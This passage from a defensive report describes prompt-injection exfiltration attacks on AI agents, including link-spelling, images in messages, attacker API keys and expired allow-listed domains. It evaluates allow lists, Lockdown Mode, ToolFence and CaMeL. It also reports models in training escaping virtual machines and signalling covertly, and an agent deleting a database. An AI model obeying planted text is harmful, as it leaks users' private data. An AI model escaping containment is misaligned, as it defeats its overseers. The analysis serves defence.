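Ayush Paul published an attack of this kind in July 2026. Willison (2026) recounts in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that it targeted the ordinary Claude chat app, which can remember facts about the user from earlier conversations. Paul built a website for an imaginary coffee shop and gave Claude a plausible reason to identify the user by moving through the site one letter at a time. Each page linked to a further page for each possible next letter. By following the links, Claude spelled out the user's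 name, employer and home city in the server's log.

The website showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. A user who opened the same address in a browser to check it would have found nothing unusual.

The amount of data that leaks through each request is easy to calculate. When an agent chooses one of N links, the server learns which one, and this conveys up to

log₂ N bits.

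With 26 links, one per letter, each request conveys about 4.7 bits. Sending a 12-letter name, or about 56 bits, takes 12 requests after the one that opens the first page. The attacker doesn't have to prepare a page for each of the roughly 95 quadrillion possible 12-letter strings, because the server can generate the next set of links whenever the agent requests a page.

Paul's pages had 27 links because they included a hyphen. אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם's blog post *The Read-Only Lie* estimates that the whole attack took about 30 requests and carried about 143 bits. It also notes that Paul had never told Claude where he came from. Claude had inferred the city from the name of a school programming event, so the leak included something Paul had no reason to think Claude knew.

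This channel is slow compared with letting the model choose any address. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If the model could write 200 of those characters itself, using 64 different symbols, each request could carry 1,200 bits. The rule therefore cut each request's capacity by a factor of about 250, even with the loophole open.

The reduction protects long documents much better than short secrets. Copying a 3,000-character contract would take about 3,000 requests, and the agent would probably be noticed or fail before it finished. A random password of 20 letters and digits would take only 20 requests if every page offered 62 links, one for each possible character.

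A limit on the number of fetches helps only somewhat, because an attacker can learn more from each fetch by putting more links on each page. Anthropic's tool lets developers set a limit but has none by default. If a developer allows five fetches and each page has one link per letter, the first fetch opens the first page and the other four reveal one letter each. With 676 links on each page, one for every pair of letters, those four fetches reveal eight letters. A useful limit would have to account for both the number of links on each page and the number of pages the agent opens.

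No single request in Paul's attack broke the rule. Each address had appeared on the previous page, and following links is a normal way to read a website. The program checked whether an address was available to Claude but not whether private data had determined which one Claude picked.

### The cost of ignoring links

Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping web fetch from following links in pages it has fetched. The company didn't pay Paul a reward, saying it had already discovered the problem internally.

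The change makes Claude less useful for research, where a page often matters mainly because of the pages it links to. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to read a review article and check 40 of the works it cites. Claude can open the article but not the links in its reference list. The researcher can paste in 40 addresses, which is much of the work, or let Claude search for each title and open the results. Searching will often find published papers, but it is less likely to find an appendix, the third page of a forum discussion or a data file that only the article links to.

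As a compromise, *The Read-Only Lie* suggests letting Claude follow links only on websites the user has named in the conversation. This would suit someone reading one long manual, who would have to confirm only one site. But the 40 cited works might be spread over a dozen publishers' sites, each needing its own confirmation. The compromise also offers no protection if the user names the attacker's site, which may look like any other coffee shop's.

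Another option is to allow links but keep private data out of the session. A researcher following citations through public literature may not need Claude to have access to memories or private files, and without them an attacker would have little to collect. This is close to Meta's design for a research assistant that browses without the user's logins. This approach fails when the research itself is confidential, as when a company's unpublished results determine what the agent looks for.

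Closing the exception didn't fully remove the channel either, because Claude can still choose among search results. If ten of those results belonged to the attacker, Claude's choice among them would convey about 3.3 bits. The attacker would have to get ten pages into one set of results, then do it again for the next letter or two, which would be much harder than putting links on their own website. Ruling out the channel entirely would require limiting which servers the agent may contact, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does.

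Developers who build their own products on Claude must make these choices themselves. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a newer, Chinese-language edition of the documentation, still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source, which suggests that the July change applied only to the chat app. Developers can now switch off each source separately, so they can accept addresses from searches but refuse those from fetched pages.

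According to the same documentation, an address counts by default as having appeared if one of the developer's tools returns it, even when the tool is only repeating something Claude wrote. If Claude writes a short program that prints an address and the developer's tool runs it, the address becomes permitted. That address could then carry as much data as one Claude was free to compose, so the restriction would no longer limit it. Anthropic provides a setting that excludes such tools, but the developer has to recognise which of them can repeat Claude's text, including in error messages.

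The tool also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or access key, unless the user or the developer's standing instructions supplied it. This check might catch a stolen key sent whole, but it isn't designed to catch a name or a city. In a letter-by-letter attack, no address has to look like a credential until the last few requests.

### A message to oneself

Data can also leave through a program that the agent doesn't control. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works with a company's email, files and Teams messages, with its user's access rights. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported in May 2026 that Cowork sent emails and Teams messages to its own user without asking, and that users had no setting to change this.

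The exception seems reasonable at first. A message to the user tells nobody else anything, and asking for approval each time would add to the stream of prompts that people already approve without reading. PromptArmor, a security company that monitors other companies' AI products, showed how such a message could still leak files:

1. The user uploads a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, which they found online. Five of its 81 lines are the attacker's.
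2. The user asks Cowork to review the week's work, and Cowork loads the skill.
3. Following the planted lines, Cowork obtains download links for the user's recent files. Anyone who has one of these links can download the file without logging in.
4. Cowork writes the user a Teams message containing images from the attacker's server, and places the download links in the images' addresses.
5. The user opens the message. Teams tries to load the images, which sends the download links to the attacker.

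The request to the attacker came from the user's own copy of Teams, not from the agent, and perhaps hours after the agent had finished. Limiting the agent's internet access would therefore not have stopped it. PromptArmor says Outlook loads images in the same way, although the demonstration used Teams.

Researchers had used images to extract data from several earlier assistants, including GitLab's and Salesforce's. Those assistants displayed the image in their own windows, and the companies responded by restricting which addresses the assistants could link to or load images from. With Cowork, the message put the image in another program, which had its own rules about what to load.

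PromptArmor's attack succeeded in all five trials, but with so few trials the true success rate could be as low as 55%, by the usual 95% bound. The planted lines were in a skill, a file the agent is supposed to obey, so the result is weak evidence of how often Cowork would follow the same text in a stranger's email. Cowork normally chose between Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may resist better. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two, the attack took more files because that model searched more thoroughly for recent documents.

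Asking for approval might not have helped much. The user would have seen a request to send themselves the weekly summary they had asked for. PromptArmor found that Cowork's record of its actions never displayed the harmful part of the message, even when the user opened the details. If an approval prompt had also left that part out, even a careful user would have had no reason to object. Many people would also schedule a weekly review to run automatically, and then nobody would be present when the agent wrote the message.

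Administrators can prevent the theft by blocking downloads from SharePoint, where Microsoft's customers store shared files, but staff can then view the files only in a browser and can't download, print or synchronise them, or open them in Word or Excel. An administrator can limit the block to particular sites or to files labelled as sensitive, which leaves the rest exposed. Refusing to load outside images in messages that the agent wrote would be far less disruptive, since a summary of someone's week rarely needs an image from an outside server.

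## Restricting where data can go: domain allow lists and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

An operator can limit where an agent sends data, even though nobody can foresee every link, image or upload that a deceived agent might use to send it. A domain allow list names the internet domains (such as example.com) that an agent may contact, and a program outside the model blocks every other connection. An allow list that left out the domain of Raghuram's server would have stopped Notion's agent from sending the client list there, however convincing the planted text was.

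### How an allow list works

In a typical setup, the agent's commands run in a sandbox or a virtual machine whose only route to the internet is a proxy, a program that passes on network requests. When a command tries to connect to a server, the proxy goes through three steps:

1. It reads the domain name in the request.
2. It looks for that name on the list. An entry can also be a wildcard, which covers every name under a domain.
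3. If it finds a match, it lets the connection through. Otherwise it refuses, and the agent gets an error.

A semantic guardrail has to recognise that a text is an attack or that an upload is theft, so an attacker can change its decision by rewording the text. The proxy only checks whether the destination's domain name is on the allow list. The adaptive attacks that defeated the twelve published defences revised a text until it got through, but rewording can't get data to a server that isn't on the list, so the attacker has to find a useful destination that is.

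However, most web traffic is encrypted, so unless the operator has set up the proxy to decrypt it, the proxy can read the domain name but not the page, the account or the content. The allow list also covers only traffic that goes through the proxy. An agent's browser tool may have its own list. When an agent's answer contains an image, the user's browser loads it, and a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of permitted sources that a website gives to the browser, usually limits where the image can come from.

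Security researchers got data past all three kinds of list between July 2025 and January 2026.

### Claude Cowork: the right company, the wrong account

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how an attacker could steal those files.

In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents. The user also uploaded a Word file from the internet that was disguised as a skill and contained planted text too small and pale to read. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with this skill, it sent the largest file to Anthropic's API without ever asking the user to approve anything. It used the attacker's API key, which was in the planted text. An API key is a secret string that identifies the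 account making a request, so the file went to the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. The file contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

Cowork's virtual machine blocked almost every domain but allowed connections to Anthropic's API. One such connection used a valid key that belonged to someone other than the user. A domain allow list can't prevent this because it restricts only which domains the machine can reach.

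Johann Rehberger found this route in the Claude chat app before Cowork existed. His Embrace The Red post *Claude Pirate* explains that the app's default network setting, "Package managers only", allowed a short list of domains, the first of which was Anthropic's API. A user who read only the setting's name would think it allowed Claude to download software and little else.

According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged Rehberger's report but didn't fix the flaw. After the Cowork demonstration, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that the company was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access. Accepting uploads only with the user's own key would be a more precise fix. The user's programs could still call Claude, but the proxy would have to decrypt each request to check the key.

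The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5, which generally resists injection better, uploaded customer records after reading a malicious integration guide. Two demonstrations don't establish how often the attack would work, and newer models would probably fall for it less often. But an allow list is meant to protect data when the model fails, and in both demonstrations it let the files out.

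### Google Antigravity: a public logging site

Antigravity, Google's code editor with built-in agents, has an allow list for the agents' browser. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reported in November 2025 that the default list included webhook.site. Anyone can create an address on that site and read every request sent to it, so an attacker can use it instead of a private server to collect stolen data. Developers use such sites to test their software, which is probably why it was on the list.

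In PromptArmor's example, a user asked Gemini, the model behind Antigravity, to follow an online guide to a payments feature. Text hidden in the guide led Gemini to collect code and passwords from the project, put them in a webhook.site URL and tell a browser subagent to open it. The passwords then appeared in the attacker's log.

Two other restrictions also failed. By default, Antigravity doesn't let Gemini read files that version control ignores, where many developers keep passwords. But this restriction applied only to Gemini's file-reading tool, so Gemini displayed the file with a terminal command instead. Claude Code's deny rules similarly don't stop a Python script from opening a protected file. Antigravity's recommended settings also let Gemini decide when a person should review a plan or command, so the review depended on a model that the attacker had already manipulated.

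Google responded to such risks with a warning that users see when they first open Antigravity. Because Google had said it already knew about the risks, PromptArmor published its findings without the usual private notice. Removing webhook.site from the allow list would have closed this route, but PromptArmor had found three other leaks that didn't involve the browser tool. In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described another leak, which used images that Antigravity displays in its chat.

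### Salesforce Agentforce: an expired domain for $5

Many companies keep customer and sales records in software from Salesforce, whose Agentforce agents can search those records and draft replies. Salesforce also offers a web form where potential customers (leads) can submit their details. In July 2025, the security firm Noma found that a stranger could use the form to steal other leads' email addresses. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces Noma's report.

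The planted text went into the form's description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters. It stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to answer that lead's questions. The agent then looked up the other leads' email addresses and put them in the web address of an image it added to its answer. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the email addresses to Noma's server.

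Salesforce's CSP should have prevented this, since it allowed images from only 22 domains and groups of domains. But one of them, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The list was presumably correct when Salesforce wrote it, but it became unsafe once the domain expired, even though no one had edited the list.

Salesforce took back the domain and, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), also stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside a list of Trusted URLs. That rule took effect on 8 September. Administrators had to list every external domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

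Recovering the domain alone might not have been enough. The old list also allowed images from every address under amazonaws.com, where Amazon's cloud customers can host files and log requests for them. An attacker could probably have rented space there instead of buying the expired domain. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* advises administrators to avoid wildcards that cover sites with user-generated content, and to block images from a domain unless the agent must show them.

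### What a domain name leaves out

Whoever currently controls a domain name decides where it leads. The name doesn't identify the account that will receive the data or the purpose of the request. For example, Anthropic's API stores files for any customer, webhook.site logs requests for any visitor, and anyone could buy my-salesforce-cms.com for $5.

Even different services from the same company can share a domain. Willison describes a leak from Superhuman, an email program, in January 2026. Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, but Google Forms runs on the same domain and saves data sent in a web address. An attacker who owned a form could collect whatever data the agent put in an image's address. Superhuman quickly fixed the problem.

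Before adding a domain, an operator should therefore ask whether a stranger could read anything the agent sends there. For many of the domains a coding agent needs, the answer is yes. A coding agent can hardly work without GitHub, for example, but Invariant Labs' attack took place entirely on GitHub, so an allow list containing only GitHub would not have stopped it.

The risk also grows quickly with the length of the list. Suppose each domain has an independent 1% chance of giving a stranger some way to read what the agent sends. The chance that at least one domain does so is then about 5% for a list of five domains and 87% for a list of 200, roughly the number in the policy that Davidovich and colleagues tested. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true figure is surely higher for sites where anyone can open an account.

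Some allow lists, such as the one in Codex, let users choose which types of request the agent may make as well as which domains it may contact. Allowing only GET requests would have blocked the upload from Claude Cowork, because submitting a file required another type of request. It wouldn't have stopped the leaks from Antigravity or Agentforce, which put the data in the URL of a GET request.

Allow lists are still worth having. An attacker who could otherwise use any server on the internet has to find a weakness in the particular list, and the operator can usually fix that weakness by deleting an entry.

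### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI went further with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that removes most destinations. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

Lockdown Mode's biggest change is that ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of requesting them from the live web, and no browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. If planted text leads ChatGPT to open an address that contains a client list, the attacker's server doesn't receive the request. An attack like Paul's, which spelled out a user's name through a series of links, should fail too, because only OpenAI could observe which stored pages ChatGPT opened.

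The table summarises the restrictions in the company's help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only | Searching those pages, though results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in its answers or fetch them from the web | Uploading and generating images |
| Deep research (long reports from many web sources) | Off | – |
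| Agent mode (ChatGPT carries out tasks itself) | Off | – |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't give it network access | Writing and editing the code |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them | Analysing files the user uploads |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections; no personal finance or shopping agents | Other uses of apps |

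Lockdown Mode does not affect memory, file uploads or conversation sharing. It also does not affect network access in Codex, so a developer who turns it on for ChatGPT has to restrict Codex separately.

In workplaces with a managed account, administrators decide which apps remain available and what each app may do. OpenAI warns them against allowing any action in an untrusted app, and against allowing write actions in a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. It considers a write action less risky if only trusted people can see what it changes. By this standard, a comment on a public GitHub repository is high risk, while the same comment on a private one may be acceptable, even though both go to the same domain. The protection therefore depends on how well administrators know who can see what.

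Lockdown Mode doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model. OpenAI says an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour or make an answer wrong. If someone asks ChatGPT to compare three suppliers' offers, for example, text hidden in one offer could make that supplier look best. No private data would leave, but the user could still sign a bad contract. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee against data leaks, which might still happen through the remaining apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

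Users with personal accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat in two clicks. They need this option because the mode blocks so much, but an attacker who hijacks an answer could use it to persuade them to turn the mode off. The answer could include the claim that a task requires live access, which would often be true.

### Who should use it?

OpenAI said in its February announcement that Lockdown Mode is "not necessary for most users". The company intends it for a small group with strong security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. For everyone else, OpenAI evidently thinks the added protection isn't worth losing deep research, agent mode and the live web.

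Willison infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't fully protect people against this kind of theft. The same announcement supports his inference, because in it OpenAI acknowledges that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. OpenAI labels those features "Elevated Risk". ChatGPT also has defences against data theft through web addresses when the mode is off, but they evidently fall short of the deterministic limits that Lockdown Mode adds.

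Prominence is also a doubtful test of who needs the mode. The attacks on Cowork, Antigravity and Agentforce didn't depend on who the victim was. They needed only an agent that held private data and read a stranger's text (the first two parts of the lethal trifecta) and a destination the attacker could reach. The help page recommends the mode more broadly than the announcement does, to people and organisations that handle sensitive data, which could include anyone who has connected their email. In OpenAI's favour, known thefts of this kind are still rare, and if the mode were on by default, people would probably turn it off because it removes so many features.

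A user can also switch modes by task, for example by keeping Lockdown Mode on while working with medical records and turning it off in a separate chat to plan a holiday. This resembles Meta's Rule of Two, under which an agent can have different abilities in different sessions, but it depends on the user remembering which chat is restricted. Memory stays on, so private details from earlier chats might be available in the unrestricted chat.

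### Training models without live internet access

OpenAI chose a stricter version of the same approach for its own research. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October 2026, describes moving the training of its most advanced models offline. These models now browse and search a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026).

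The immediate cause was an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got online through a badly configured DNS server, one of the machines that translate domain names into network addresses. OpenAI paused its most advanced training until 1 October. Operators have to control other traffic besides web requests, including DNS lookups. These happen in the background before most connections, and operators can easily forget them when writing rules for web addresses.

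OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the new setup. Some agents combined several software bugs to escape from their virtual machines. Others passed signals between supposedly separate machines through the timing of shared hardware, without using a network connection. OpenAI reported that the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about. Complete isolation isn't possible yet because running and monitoring the tests requires some outside connections.

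On 18 November, OpenAI included offline training in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a wider account of its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Although that is quick for a person, it is slow compared with software such as the PocketOS agent, which deleted a database in nine seconds. Anthropic similarly cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations on 9 October.

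OpenAI's decision to keep its own models offline is consistent with its advice that most customers don't need Lockdown Mode. As the October post points out, a model in development may not have finished its safety training. The main worry in training is also what the model might do by itself, even without planted text. And researchers can work with this restriction more easily than customers can, because they can design training tasks around stored pages, while a customer tracking a parcel needs the current version of the tracking page.

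### What the support assistant can still do

Suppose the shop gives its support assistant an allow list with the shop's systems and the sites of three couriers and a few manufacturers. The table compares this with unrestricted access and with no outgoing access. With no outgoing access, the assistant can read the shop's data but can't contact the web or post anything.

| Task or leak | Open access | Allow list | No outgoing access |
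|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket and look up the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check a parcel's location | Yes | With the three listed couriers | Only if the order record includes it |
| Look up a product on its manufacturer's site | Yes | If the site is on the list | Only in a stored copy |
| Open a link that a customer has sent | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Reply to the customer | Yes | Yes | No, but it can draft a reply for staff |
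| Leak: data sent to the attacker's own server | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Leak: another customer's data in a reply | Possible | Possible | Only if staff send the draft |

With the allow list, the assistant can still do most of its routine work. It mainly loses the ability to open links from customers, such as a photo of a damaged parcel on an image-sharing site or a competitor's page in a request to match a price. The shop could add the image-sharing site to the list, but anyone can open an account there, so a stranger could read what the assistant sends. Letting customers attach photos directly to their tickets would be safer.

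Couriers' sites need the same scrutiny. If one of them lets anyone with a parcel number leave a note for the recipient, a hijacked assistant could write another customer's details in a note on the attacker's parcel. The shop can avoid that risk by having an ordinary program, with no language model, collect the tracking data every hour and save it in the order records. The assistant could then answer most delivery questions without browsing, although the information might be up to an hour old.

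Replies are much harder to replace because answering customers is the assistant's job. If it couldn't reply, staff would have to send every message. But as long as it can, the attack through a planted ticket still works, because the assistant's reply to the attacker goes to the shop's own ticket system. The domain is the same whether the reply contains the attacker's order history or another customer's, so a domain allow list can't block one and allow the other.

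## Rules on arguments and data flow: ToolFence and CaMeL

A rule can tell those two replies apart only if it checks whose order history the reply contains and who will receive it. ToolFence, a system from 2026, checks each call's arguments as well as the tool. CaMeL, an older design, fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted data comes in and tracks each value from its source to its destination.

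### A permitted tool with the attacker's argument

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the organisers' email address on a conference website and send them a booking form. The operator permits "send email", and the task needs it. If an attacker has planted a false address on the page, the agent makes the same tool call but sends the form to the attacker. A list of permitted tools can't stop this, and a person approving the email would catch it only if they already knew the right address.

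Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call this within-tool hijacking. They examined 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal in the AgentDojo benchmark. In 524 of them, the attacker needs at least one tool that the user's task doesn't, so a strict list of tools for each task would be enough. In 85 (14%), the attacker needs only the user's tools and changes an argument, such as a recipient or a file path. The share is 29% in the banking tasks. (The other 20 combinations didn't fit either description.)

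### How ToolFence authorises an argument

Before the agent starts, a separate language model turns the user's request into a list of narrow permissions. This model reads the request and operator-reviewed tool descriptions, but nothing a stranger wrote. Each permission covers one tool, limits how many times the agent may use it, and sets a rule for each argument. The rule can require an exact value from the user's request or a value from a named source, such as one field of a particular tool's output. If the argument isn't sensitive, the rule can leave it unrestricted.

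A conventional program then compares every call with the list. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the user has authorised a single payment of $100 to BillPay. If planted text makes the agent propose paying $100 to Mallory, the program refuses because the recipient doesn't match. It would also refuse a second payment to BillPay, because the user authorised only one.

The first list will often be incomplete, since the model that wrote it had to predict the task's steps. When the agent proposes a call that the list doesn't cover, another model decides whether the user's request justifies a new permission. A fixed program enforces the list, but ToolFence still relies on a model's judgement to write and extend it.

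A rule like this would stop the attack on the support assistant at its first call. The shop could require the customer number in every database query to match the account that filed the ticket. The ticket system supplies the account's number, so the attacker can't change it by rewording the ticket. The assistant could still read internal notes on faulty products, which it couldn't do with only the customer's privileges. But it couldn't do a few legitimate jobs, such as helping someone whose gift was ordered from another person's account.

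### ToolFence's results

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. These are the results for the model Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Where the attack enters | Attacks succeed, no defence | With ToolFence | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB | Tool results and the agent's memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
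| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Several records, each with part of the attack | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

ToolFence reduces the ordinary work an agent completes only slightly, far less than the stricter detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. The argument rules seem to provide much of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. When they kept the rules but stopped the list from growing, attacks succeeded about as often as with the full system, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack, down from 44.3%. A model that judged every call separately, much as auto mode's classifier does, let through 7.0% of attacks and took twice as long as ToolFence.

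AgentLAB is harder because its attacks make the harmful step look like a necessary part of the job, with supporting evidence spread across emails, calendar entries and files. The reviewing model then sometimes grants an overly broad permission. Attackers got past the twelve published defences in a similar way, by presenting their task as a prerequisite for the user's.

Checking where a value came from also can't show that the value is correct. In a separate test of the permission rules, ToolFence wrongly allowed five calls, all from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The same problem would arise if the user asked the agent to pay the account named on a bill that an attacker had altered, because the number would come from the source the user chose.

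### CaMeL writes the plan first

ToolFence keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model reads untrusted text and then picks its next call. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the loop. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide an agent into one model that can act and another that reads what strangers wrote. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the design, explain how CaMeL works:

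1. A planning model receives the user's request, but no untrusted data. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables, and the planning model doesn't read them.
3. Where the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only the item the plan asked for, such as an email address.
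4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy (a small function that somebody has written) checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

In a three-step example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a user wants to tell Bob about a 3 pm meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel's messages. Suppose an attacker has posted two messages there, one telling the agent to send the company's files to an outsider and one giving a false address for Bob.

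| Step in the plan | What the attacker's messages can do | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Read the channel | Nothing yet, because they only fill a variable | The messages are untrusted |
| Have the quarantined model find Bob's address | Make it return the false address | The address came from the channel through the quarantined model |
| Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address | Redirect the message, unless a policy refuses the call | The text is trusted and the address isn't |

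The instruction to send files has no effect, because no line of the plan sends files and the planning model has already finished running. The false address is harder to deal with. Nikolaou and colleagues list a policy that forbids direct messages to an untrusted recipient, which would stop the attack. But it would also stop the message if the address really were Bob's, because his real address would come from the same channel and have the same label. The user would have to confirm the address, or the plan would have to take it from a source the company trusts, such as a staff directory. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which analyses such systems mathematically, has a similar example in which planted text can't alter an email's subject or body but may still determine its recipient.

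The labels on who may read a value can catch leaks even when no attacker is involved. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to them yet, has asked about them. Anything the agent writes after reading both emails may go only to people who could read both:

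{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore can't send its answer to Marco without asking Alex. If the support assistant wrote a reply from two customers' records, the same calculation would leave only the shop's staff as permitted readers, and the harness would hold the reply back. Fine-grained tokens, domain allow lists and approvals of single calls can't make this check because none of them records what went into the reply.

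### What the guarantee covers and leaves out

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls that its plan provides for, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. An attacker can't get round this by rewording the planted text, since the planning model never reads it. The policies also protect data, but only as far as their rules cover it.

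That leaves several ways for untrusted text to do harm:

- It can make the quarantined model's answer wrong, just as it can mislead ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode.
- It can choose between branches of the plan. If the plan pays an invoice only when the invoice is overdue, the text of the invoice can trigger the payment.
- It can reach the planning model through something CaMeL trusts. The attacks in MCPTox are in tool descriptions, and in Li and colleagues' tests they succeeded against CaMeL 12.3% of the time with Qwen3-max.
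- It can leak data indirectly. CaMeL's interpreter sometimes misses that a value depends on an untrusted condition, and policy failures can reveal information when the system retries a task.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which has machine-checked proofs, shows that refused calls can also leak private data if an attacker sees their arguments. Showing the attacker only which tool CaMeL refused is harmless. The paper also confirms why labels are necessary. In a system with two models but no labels, an attacker can get the quarantined model to quote private notes in a reply, which the plan then sends as intended.

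The guarantee also fails when one protected agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, one to direct the work, one to query a database and one to send messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The directing agent included the summary, with the instruction in it, in its request to the messaging agent. Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the messaging agent's plan included an email to the outside address because its planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user.

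The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains tool output. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, the attack success rate across five models averaged 12.9% without a defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL. These tests used no policies, so they measure the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

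### What CaMeL costs in completed work

Other teams have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo with older and newer models. The table gives results from Li and colleagues and from *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a rival defence.

| Test by | Model | Attacks succeed, no defence | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
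| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0% | 59.8% | 37.1% |
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 27.3% | 0.7% | 67.4% | 30.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.8% | 0% | 87.3% | 29.1% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but agents using it failed between a third and two thirds of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Both teams were testing CaMeL as a competitor to their own system and had little reason to tune it, which could explain some of the loss. For example, CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, and Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results only after adding the output format to every tool's description.

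Most of the failures they examined had a more basic cause, which was that the plan couldn't adapt to what the agent found. An ordinary agent can open a file, discover that it needs a second file and open that too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model foresaw the need. In other cases, a subordinate agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the rest of the plan then used.

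This weakness is most severe on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the next step often depends on what the agent has just read. Xiong and colleagues report that Qwen3.8-Flash completed 73.3% of its tasks without a defence and GPT-4o mini completed 46.7%, but neither completed any with CaMeL. Because both models scored zero, it is quite likely that CaMeL was a poor fit for the test setup, but one would expect its design to lower completion rates on these tasks anyway.

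More capable models write better plans. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, those two models had less to gain from a defence. Without one, attacks in the adapted AgentDojo tests succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

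CaMeL is also slow. In 200 AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task, about 13 times as long as without a defence. ToolFence took 10.3 seconds, 1.6 times as long as without a defence. A delay of more than a minute hardly matters for a report that runs overnight, but it would annoy a customer waiting for an answer in a chat.

### Who writes the policies?

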